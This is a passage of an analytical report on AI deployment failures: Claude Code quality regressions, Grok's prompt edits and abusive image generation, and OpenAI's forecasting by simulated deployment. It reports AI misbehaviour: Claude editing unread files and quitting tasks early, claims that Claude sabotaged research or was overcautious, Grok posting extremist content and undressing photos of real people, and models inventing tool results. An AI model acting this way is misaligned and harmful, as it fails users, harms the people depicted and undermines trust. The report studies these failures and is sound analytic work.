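Anthropic disclosed the problems in stages. It first admitted, in a statement Willison (2025) quoted at the time, that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours from 25 to 28 August and that Opus 4 had the same fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported two more bugs on 9 September, added three days later that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and linked to the full postmortem on 17 September. Anthropic probably reported what it knew as it learned it, but a customer who had complained about Sonnet 4 in early August waited more than a month for an explanation.

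### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

The second episode involved the harness. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the episode did not affect the company's API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The trade-off was deliberate, and Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box. But a slight loss on average can be a large loss for some people. If nine tasks in ten are easy and unaffected, while the tenth is hard and becomes 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average success rate falls by only two points.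 Engineers who do hard work all day lose the full 20. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the change and called it the wrong trade-off.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money. Anthropic caches recently processed text so that Claude doesn't have to process the whole conversation again on every turn. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and Claude then has to reprocess everything when the user resumes the session. To reduce the amount of text to process, engineers set Claude Code to clear the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

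Claude still had a record of its edits, but not of its reasons for making them. If the user sent a message during a task, Claude lost its reasoning for that task too. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Deleting text also meant that later requests no longer matched the cache, so each turn took more computation. Anthropic believes this is why some people reported reaching their usage limits unusually quickly. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

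The last change came with the launch of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model was wordy, which made it better at hard problems but also meant it used more tokens. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. (A tool call is an instruction from the model to the harness, such as to open a file.) Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the line on 20 April.

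These dates help explain why the complaints were confusing. Two faults overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three was active from 10 to 16 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms differed widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on.

### The audit of Ben Vanik's session logs

Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's own computer, so customers could investigate for themselves. Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD, filed the most detailed complaint on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026) presents the analysis, which drew on 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April and 234,760 tool calls. Ben Vanik identifies himself as the report's author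 but notes that Claude produced it from his data.

The audit's most useful measure was how many files Claude read for each file it edited. This ratio was 6.6 up to 12 February and fell to 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits made to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Editing code without reading it first causes errors, so these numbers fit the complaints well.

Vanik's logs also contained an encrypted signature for each block of reasoning. Where the reasoning was also readable, the correlation between its length and the signature's length was 0.971. The audit used signature length to estimate that the median length of reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. It also found that readable reasoning disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March, and suggested that this had concealed the decline.

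Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the discussion site Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the company had hidden Claude's reasoning from the display without changing the reasoning itself. He said someone analysing local logs might therefore think the reasoning was missing. But he accepted that two changes would have affected reasoning depth: the medium effort default and "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason. He defended both changes, saying they had been carefully evaluated. Another user in the thread wrote that he had not noticed the lower default until the output got much worse, and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

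Hidden reasoning can't explain the February decline, because readable reasoning disappeared only in March. The three changes in Anthropic's postmortem can't explain it either, because the earliest was on 4 March. Adaptive thinking arrived at the right time, and one reader of a later comment by Cherny understood him to mean that it had a bug and allocated too little reasoning. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. But the new model arrived on the same day, so the effects of adaptive thinking and the new weights can't be separated in Vanik's logs.

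I would not put much weight on the exact figures either.

The ratio of reads to edits fell 71%, from 21.8 in the first partial week to 6.3 in the next. This drop came within the period that the audit treats as good, and it was as large as the later decline that the audit attributes to Anthropic. Vanik was also changing how he worked. He ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February, and at times ten or more across ten projects in March. His script to catch Claude stopping early or dodging responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but he wrote it in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero means little unless he also searched the older logs. The audit is good evidence that something had changed for one demanding user, but weaker evidence of how much or why.

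### Why tests, reviewers and staff missed the faults

In 2025 Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary releases. The benchmarks did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray token breaks a line of code, Claude may see the error message and fix the line. The task still passes with the same score, even though a user would have seen the mistake and waited longer.

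The cache bug of 2026 got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and "dogfooding", in which staff use their own product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a five-minute test in a fresh session would never trigger it. The bug also lay where Claude Code's context handling, the API and the reasoning feature meet, so a reviewer looking at only one of them could easily miss it.

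Staff use should have been better at finding the bug, since employees take breaks during their sessions. But an internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers missed it even when they tested the external version, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

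Anthropic's limits on reading users' conversations slowed the 2025 investigation further, because engineers could know that complaints were rising but be unable to read the conversations that had gone wrong. Without such limits, though, staff would read private conversations whenever a score looked odd. The limits also make voluntary reports more valuable, and Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to fix the 2026 faults. Automated summaries of traffic that conceal individual users can partly solve the problem, and the section on open-source tools covers them.

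By contrast, outside investigators such as Vanik could read their own sessions but not the full reasoning behind them. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the API returns at most a summary of the reasoning, and that Anthropic holds the key to the encrypted version.

### How many trials it takes to see a small loss

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". We can calculate how noisy they are. Suppose that testers give one group of tasks to the old version and a separate group to the new one, with true pass rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The number of trials needed in each group is roughly

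$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions will cause a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 70% to 67%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2100 + 0.2211)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}750.$$

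Suppose that a routing fault affects only 0.8% of requests and lowers the pass rate on those requests by 30 points. (The 30 points are invented, since Anthropic has not published the true figure.) The overall pass rate falls by $0.008 \times 30 = 0.24$ points, and detecting that drop takes about 570,000 trials per group. Halving the affected share would quadruple the trials needed, because their number is inversely proportional to the square of the overall drop.

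| What testers compare | Difference in pass rate | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, each slightly worse | 3 points | about 3,750 |
| All requests, 16% of them misrouted | 4.8 points | about 1,500 |
| All requests, 0.8% of them misrouted | 0.24 points | about 570,000 |
| Misrouted requests against correctly routed ones | 30 points | about 40 |

The last row shows why it helps to measure each pool of servers separately. Forty trials on the faulty pool and 40 on a healthy one detect the fault as well as more than a million trials on the mixture. Checking many pools requires a stricter threshold because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, but even 50 comparisons require only about 85 trials per pool.

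The long-context servers may have worked well for the long requests they were meant to handle, so a test that sent each pool its intended kind of request could have passed. To find the problem, engineers would need to record which server answered each request and look at combinations of request and server that were never supposed to occur.

Paired tests help with faults that affect everyone. Testers give the same tasks to both versions, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Only tasks on which the versions disagree then matter. Let $b$ be the share that the old version passes and the new one fails, and $c$ the reverse. The number of tasks needed is

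$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,(b + c) - (b - c)^2\,]}{(b - c)^2}.$$

If $b$ is 5% and $c$ is 2%, the pass rate again falls by three points, but about 600 tasks are enough, or 1,200 runs instead of 7,500. The reduction depends on how consistent the model is. Because Claude picks tokens at random, the same version may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, and such disagreements raise $b$ and $c$ without reflecting any change in quality. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Even with pairing, detecting the diluted routing fault would take about 95,000 tasks at the same level of background disagreement.

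Outside trackers run far too few tasks to detect losses like these. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that ran 50 coding tasks a day. The article puts the smallest statistically significant change at 13.8 points for one day's results, 4.8 points for 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400. A true drop exactly as large as one of these thresholds would register as significant only about half the time. A single day's drop would have to be nearly 20 points to be detected 80% of the time.

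A co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench made a similar criticism in a Hacker News discussion of such a tracker, recommending 300 tasks and five or ten runs a day. In the same discussion, Thariq, of the Claude Code team, said that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January 2026 and rolled it back two days later. So the company found at least one harness fault quickly, but he did not explain how.

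### Better regression suites and prompt ablations

The easiest way to reduce the number of trials in a chatbot's regression suite is to replace statistical tests with checks that have a definite right answer, as ordinary software tests do. For the cache bug, a test could resume a session after a simulated hour, send three messages and check that the third request still contains the reasoning from the first. For the compiler fault, a test could compare the fast method's top candidates with those of the exact method. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a check of this kind for unexpected characters in the output. None of these checks needs a grader, and a few runs under the right conditions may be enough.

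Finding the conditions that trigger a bug is the difficult part, since the compiler bug appeared only at some batch sizes. A good test suite therefore varies the conditions as well as the prompts, including resumed sessions, long conversations, every type of chip and users' actual settings. It should also record how Claude reached its answer, because the number of tool calls or unread files may change before the pass rate does.

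Anthropic promised to continue running ablations on system prompts, in which engineers remove one line at a time and rerun the tests to measure that line's effect. A 40-line prompt requires testing 41 versions. At 3,750 trials per version, that is over 150,000 runs, though pairing could reduce the total to about 25,000. If all 40 lines are harmless, testers should still expect about two false alarms at the usual 5% threshold.

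This makes the 3% drop from the length limit a little uncertain. Anthropic ran several evaluations and reports the one where scores fell, without giving the number of trials. The drop appeared in both models, so chance is a less likely explanation, and removing one line had almost no downside, so reverting it was sensible either way. Testing the removal of one line at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Anthropic believes the limit lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes, and 40 lines form 780 pairs, too many to test routinely.

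### What Anthropic promised to change

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, to use tests that better distinguish working software from broken, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Some of this may have worked, since in 2026 the company could immediately confirm that its API and serving systems were healthy. But the new faults were in Claude Code, which sits on top of the API, so tests that call the API directly would miss them.

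The 2026 promises cover that gap. More employees will use the exact public build of Claude Code. Every change to its system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and new tools will make prompt changes easier to review. These controls are for authorised edits that turn out badly, not unauthorised ones like those xAI reported with Grok. Engineers will gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence, with a soak period before each wider release so that slow faults have time to appear.

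The soak periods would probably have helped with the effort setting, which users disliked soon after its release. They might not have caught the cache bug, because engineers saw the change that caused it as a way to save money. They did not expect it to affect intelligence, so they might not have applied the stricter rule. Longer testing also doesn't help without the right measurement, as with the length limit, which had already passed weeks of internal testing.

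Anthropic also plans to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When engineers retested the reviewer on the changes that had caused the cache bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug. Anthropic also does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on harmless changes, so it is unclear how well it can tell them apart from harmful ones.

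Explanations given after a fault may also come too late for customers. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal while the fault is happening. By then, Fortune (2026) had reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. The word "silence" in LeadDev's title is slightly unfair, since Anthropic had announced the effort change and Cherny had publicly answered the audit. However, neither told users about the cache bug while it was active.

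### Hidden limits in June and sabotage claims in November

The disputes that followed were more about Anthropic's credibility than its new procedures. In its April postmortem, the company wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." On 9 June, less than seven weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5 with undisclosed safeguards that made the model less capable for people developing advanced AI models. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that the safeguards affected work on training pipelines and chip designs, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called the practice "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days, as Dent's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026) also reports.

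No regression suite would have prevented this, because the model was doing what Anthropic wanted. But it changed how users interpreted later faults. On 24 November the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude tries to sabotage research "at every stage", in a post viewed nearly 3 million times. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) describes the evidence that another developer, known as Astropulse, posted three days later. He compared an image model he had built with Claude, trained for 24,000 steps, with one built with Google's Gemini Neon, trained for only 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and found that removing Claude's changes made one process 1.6 times faster.

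Anthropic replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and called the June limits "a mistake". Levytam's *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (2026) reports that the company attributed some of the recent reports to overcaution in the model. The complaints covered a range of uses besides AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). That range fits a general fault or ordinary bad code at least as well as a policy against AI researchers.

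Astropulse's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because it involves one project built once with each model, and a second model reviewing almost any codebase will find something to speed up. Testers could learn more by writing several hundred programming tasks in two versions, one presented as AI research and the other as something unrelated, with the same code underneath. If Claude did equally well on both, deliberate sabotage of AI research would be hard to believe. If it did worse on the research versions, testers would still need to find out whether the cause was overcaution or sabotage, for instance by checking whether Claude openly declined part of the work or handed over bad code and called it finished.

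## Grok's prompt changes and image tool

Elon Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok. When someone tags @grok in a post, Grok replies publicly from its own account without a person approving the reply first. People can also talk to Grok privately in an app or on a website.

Grok's public account went badly wrong three times in under a year. In May 2025 somebody edited its system prompt without permission, in July an update brought back old instructions, and around New Year 2026 users had it alter photos of real women and children to undress them. These failures mostly involved basic controls that xAI lacked or that its staff could bypass, whereas Anthropic's cache bug had slipped through several layers of checks.

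### The unauthorised edit of May 2025

*xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that early on Wednesday 14 May, Grok began replying to dozens of posts on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Anyone who read the replies could see the fault. xAI explained the fault on Thursday, so the modification was probably live for a day or so at most, though the company did not say when it removed it.

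In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said the prompt edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke internal policy. xAI disclosed neither the wording nor who was responsible, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's replies to users stated that its prompt required it to accept the white genocide narrative as real, but chatbots often make up such explanations.

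xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt edit for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. That time, Grok had briefly censored some sources. The company did have a review process by May, and the editor got around it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what xAI promised next: to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock.

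### How to control changes to a prompt

Staff can easily ignore a rule that requires review of prompt edits, so companies can have software enforce it. Staff keep the prompt in a shared repository, and the release system accepts a new version only after a second person has approved it. Bypassing this requires direct access to the live servers, which few people should have. A program can also compare the live prompt with the last approved version every minute and alert staff if they differ. Unless the editor could also switch off the alert, this would have caught the May edit within minutes, without anyone having to judge whether the new text was harmful.

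A two-day review would have delayed OpenAI's late-night prompt edit to reduce GPT-4o's flattery. In emergencies like that, it makes sense to let one on-call colleague approve the edit and hold the full review the next morning.

A reviewer can't reliably predict the effect of a new prompt line by reading it. Review therefore works best alongside tests, such as prompt ablation, and a gradual rollout.

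xAI did publish its prompts, and it updated the public files after the July incident. Outsiders can now compare versions and object to a line. This is more openness than many companies offer, and xAI deserves some credit for it. But a file on GitHub doesn't prove that the servers are using the same text, and other software may add instructions of its own before the model receives a message.

It is harder to tell whether xAI tightened its review. xAI never said what the new checks were, and the July fault was no test of them because it came from a code update rather than an unauthorised edit.

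### Sixteen hours of old instructions in July 2025

At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the model does. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update unexpectedly included instructions the company had retired, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* describes how Grok began to draw directly on existing posts, even when they contained extremist views. The chatbot praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler".

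The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then paused Grok's public replies and deleted some of the posts, but it did not say how many. In a statement quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), it credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it spot the problem. xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring less than two months earlier, so 16 hours was a long time to leave the update live. Either the monitoring team did not exist yet or it did not have the tools or authority to act quickly.

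If xAI had rolled out the new code gradually, starting with 1% of replies, 16 hours would have produced about as many bad replies as ten minutes at full scale. A gradual rollout protects people less on a public chatbot than on a private one, though, because many people can see a single public reply. A simple regression test could also have stopped the update before release. Engineers could have tagged Grok under a hundred extremist posts and checked whether it agreed with them.

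xAI said that the faulty code was independent of the underlying language model. Musk gave other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and three days later he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* records. These explanations are compatible. A model that has learned from a great deal of hateful text may be more likely to produce it, and an instruction to imitate other people's posts may bring it out. xAI evidently thought that the public account was the main problem, since it left private chat running.

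xAI removed the deprecated code, restructured the system and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. A check before posting is a sensible control for an account like this. But an account that checks its text for hate speech can still publish an abusive picture, as Grok did six months later.

### What public posting adds

A user could reply to a woman's own photo with a request to undress her, and Grok's account would post the result in public, where she and her followers might see it. If a private chatbot produces a cruel picture of somebody's classmate, the user still has to decide to share it.

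Other people can also learn the trick from public replies, because each reply appears with the request that produced it. A reader can copy the wording and try it on someone else. Deleting a post doesn't remove the copies that people have already saved.

Public posting at least lets outsiders measure the harm. Researchers could count Grok's images on X because its account had posted them, but only xAI can count what people made privately in the app.

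### The image tool at New Year 2026

Users began asking Grok to alter photos of real people in late December 2025. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. X's staff would almost certainly have noticed this fourteenfold increase. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement after a four-day surge in traffic, without mentioning the images. As with the GPT-4o update, engagement rose while the product was hurting people.

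Women who found altered pictures of themselves protested publicly. Three groups then measured how many of Grok's images were sexualised.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December on | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
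| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, in a report dated 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center, a campaign group, also used AI-assisted classification. It counted images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 12,995 such images in its sample. The Center used this count to estimate the total among all the images Grok had posted.

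The estimates differ mainly because of these definitions. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women. Such images of women made up about 43% of its whole collection, close to the Times' 41%. The Center is not a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January. The Center's result still looks plausible because its definition was much wider.

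The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives the estimate a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure isn't comparable because it includes non-sexual images.

None of these figures counts victims. One person may appear in hundreds of images, and some people may have edited photos of themselves. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess consent. Even so, the scale was extraordinary. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

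### Could tests or a switch have stopped it?

Testing would have found this fault easily. If someone had drawn ten images at random from Grok's output in early January, the chance of seeing no sexualised woman would have been about 0.5%, even at the Times' lower rate:

$$(1 - 0.41)^{10} \approx 0.005.$$

To check for abuse before launch, testers could use photos of consenting adults, ask for the edits a malicious user would want, and vary the wording, since a chatbot may refuse one request but fulfill a similar one. After X banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Testers also need to test the feature everywhere it is available.

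It is unclear whether xAI ran such tests and accepted the results or never ran them. Staffing may be part of the explanation. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post (cited in Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users late that year, or one safety worker for every 28 to 42 million users. The staffing and user figures are both uncertain, and other employees may have worked on safety too.

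The fastest remedy for a problem with a live feature is a switch that disables only that feature. Programmers usually build it as a setting that the software checks on each request, so staff can turn the feature off in seconds without releasing new code. The setting can also apply to a single country or group of users. xAI could have used such a switch to turn off edits to photos of people and leave the rest of Grok running.

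xAI clearly had some switches. In July it had stopped public replies without closing private chat, and on 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images but left paying users free to continue. The ban on revealing edits of real people followed on 14 January, two weeks after the surge began. X also blocked the feature in places where it was illegal.

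These limits applied to the Grok account on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported a week later that the standalone app still undressed people. Reuters also found that Grok kept making sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### xAI's defence and its critics

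xAI's defence has changed with the incident. In May it blamed a rogue edit and offered transparency, and in July it apologised and blamed old code. In January xAI and X did not answer the Times' questions, but X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

Musk has also presented the pressure on X as an attack on free speech. This argument has some merit. A regulator that can punish a chatbot's political answers could use that power against opinions it dislikes, and a picture of a politician in a bikini may be legitimate satire. A company that wants its chatbot to be less cautious than its rivals will also have to accept some offensive answers.

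The argument is weak for the January images, many of which showed private individuals. Vergnolle, who studies the EU's platform law, points out that child sexual abuse material is the kind of content that is most clearly illegal. A social network can usually say that it only carries what other people publish, but that is much harder to say about Grok's replies, because xAI's model made the pictures and its account posted them.

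Vergnolle argues that xAI removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The weak safety team and slow response fit this view, but they fit ordinary carelessness about as well. Lawsuits allege that Grok lacked "industry-standard guardrails" and that xAI trained it on child sexual abuse material. If true, the second allegation would be far more serious than a failure to test.

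### Investigations in the EU and elsewhere

On 26 January 2026 the EU opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two duties at issue. X must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including the spread of illegal content. It must also send the Commission a risk report before it adds any Grok feature that would critically change those risks. The second duty comes close to legally requiring abuse testing, since a company can't describe a feature's risks without considering how people might misuse it.

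Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026. Its €120 million fine against X in late 2025 was for other violations, and the EU accepted X's remedies for those in July (Lecourrier.vn, *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

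Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or 7% of annual turnover and names national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers. The ban applies to the AI system, so it should cover private use of an app as well as public posts. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had yet to enforce the first one. That is a fair complaint about X, but the older law would do less about a standalone app that publishes nothing.

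India, Malaysia and the United States also opened investigations in January. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Turkey had already banned Grok in July 2025 for insulting its president.

### The British investigation

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Under the Online Safety Act, X must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. But the law has a large gap. Ofcom found that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, even though X's restrictions had not covered xAI's app and website (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

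Ofcom also planned its own audit of Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices that its researchers controlled. Such an audit lets a regulator test what users can do instead of relying on what the company reports.

The case was still open in late 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside the child protection part without a finding. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, which X fixed immediately. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, a court can order internet providers to block a site.

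These powers work too slowly to stop something like the January surge. Griffiths, Ofcom's head of online safety, admits in *Online Safety Act* (2026), an October letter to a parliamentary committee, that the court process does not allow "particularly speedy action". Even an interim order needs about as much evidence as a full one. He suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order a company to take interim action in urgent cases, with suitable limits. With such a power, Ofcom might have made X switch off photo edits in the first week of January, when Grok was posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

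## Replaying real conversations to predict failures before release

Grok's image fault affected about two in five pictures, so a random sample of ten would have been enough to expose it. Most chatbot faults are hundreds or thousands of times rarer, so testers need a very large sample of conversations that resemble real use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to get such a sample before a release, which it calls deployment simulation. Its researchers take conversations that people had with the current model, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. The count is also a forecast of how often the new model will reply badly after release, so OpenAI can check it against real use.

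### How a simulated deployment works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to test a model $X$ that OpenAI wants to release in place of model $Y$. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$. They delete everything after each chosen message, starting with $Y$'s reply, and keep the rest as a prefix. $X$ then writes its own reply to the prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.

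Next, an automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add anything important to their list, write instructions for a grader for each item, and freeze those instructions. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour. If the company releases $X$, the same graders label a sample of its real replies. For a behaviour $c$, the method assumes that

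$$r_c(X \to Y) \approx r_c(X),$$

where the left side is the rate when $X$ continues $Y$'s conversations and the right side is the rate when $X$ talks to its own users.

Freezing the graders is important because making one stricter after the release would make an accurate forecast look like an underestimate. Without the freeze, the researchers could also unintentionally adjust a grader until the predicted and observed rates agreed.

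The main advantage of replaying real conversations is that nobody has to write prompts. A conventional test suite needs a new set of prompts for each new fault, while replay needs only a new grader. Engineers can also cover more situations by replaying more conversations, which takes computing power but little extra work.

The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removes identifying information first. The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, such as one where a user uploads a blood test and asks what it means.

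### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of prohibited or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

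The team made its forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the real rates, so nobody could have fitted the new forecasts to the results.

The researchers compared the simulation with two methods that require fewer resources. One was the set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already uses in launch decisions, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

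The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among the content categories that both methods covered, 13 real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 across the three launches. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

This gap is less solid than it looks. The simulation was right and the difficult prompts wrong in only five cases, three of which concerned extremism. None of the models had given extremist replies to the difficult prompts, so those prompts gave no basis for predicting the direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. Still, a company would also want to know that a test set every model passes cannot be used to predict change.

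The forecast rates were also close to the real ones. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, the correlation between them was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 6.7 or 15 in 100,000.

### Was it better than assuming no change?

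A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the rates in the paper is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The registered test came to a similar conclusion. It scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the real result. If graders flagged $K$ of $N$ real replies, the score was

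$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

and a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three if it had no real advantage.

Some of the individual forecasts show why the average was so poor.

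| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
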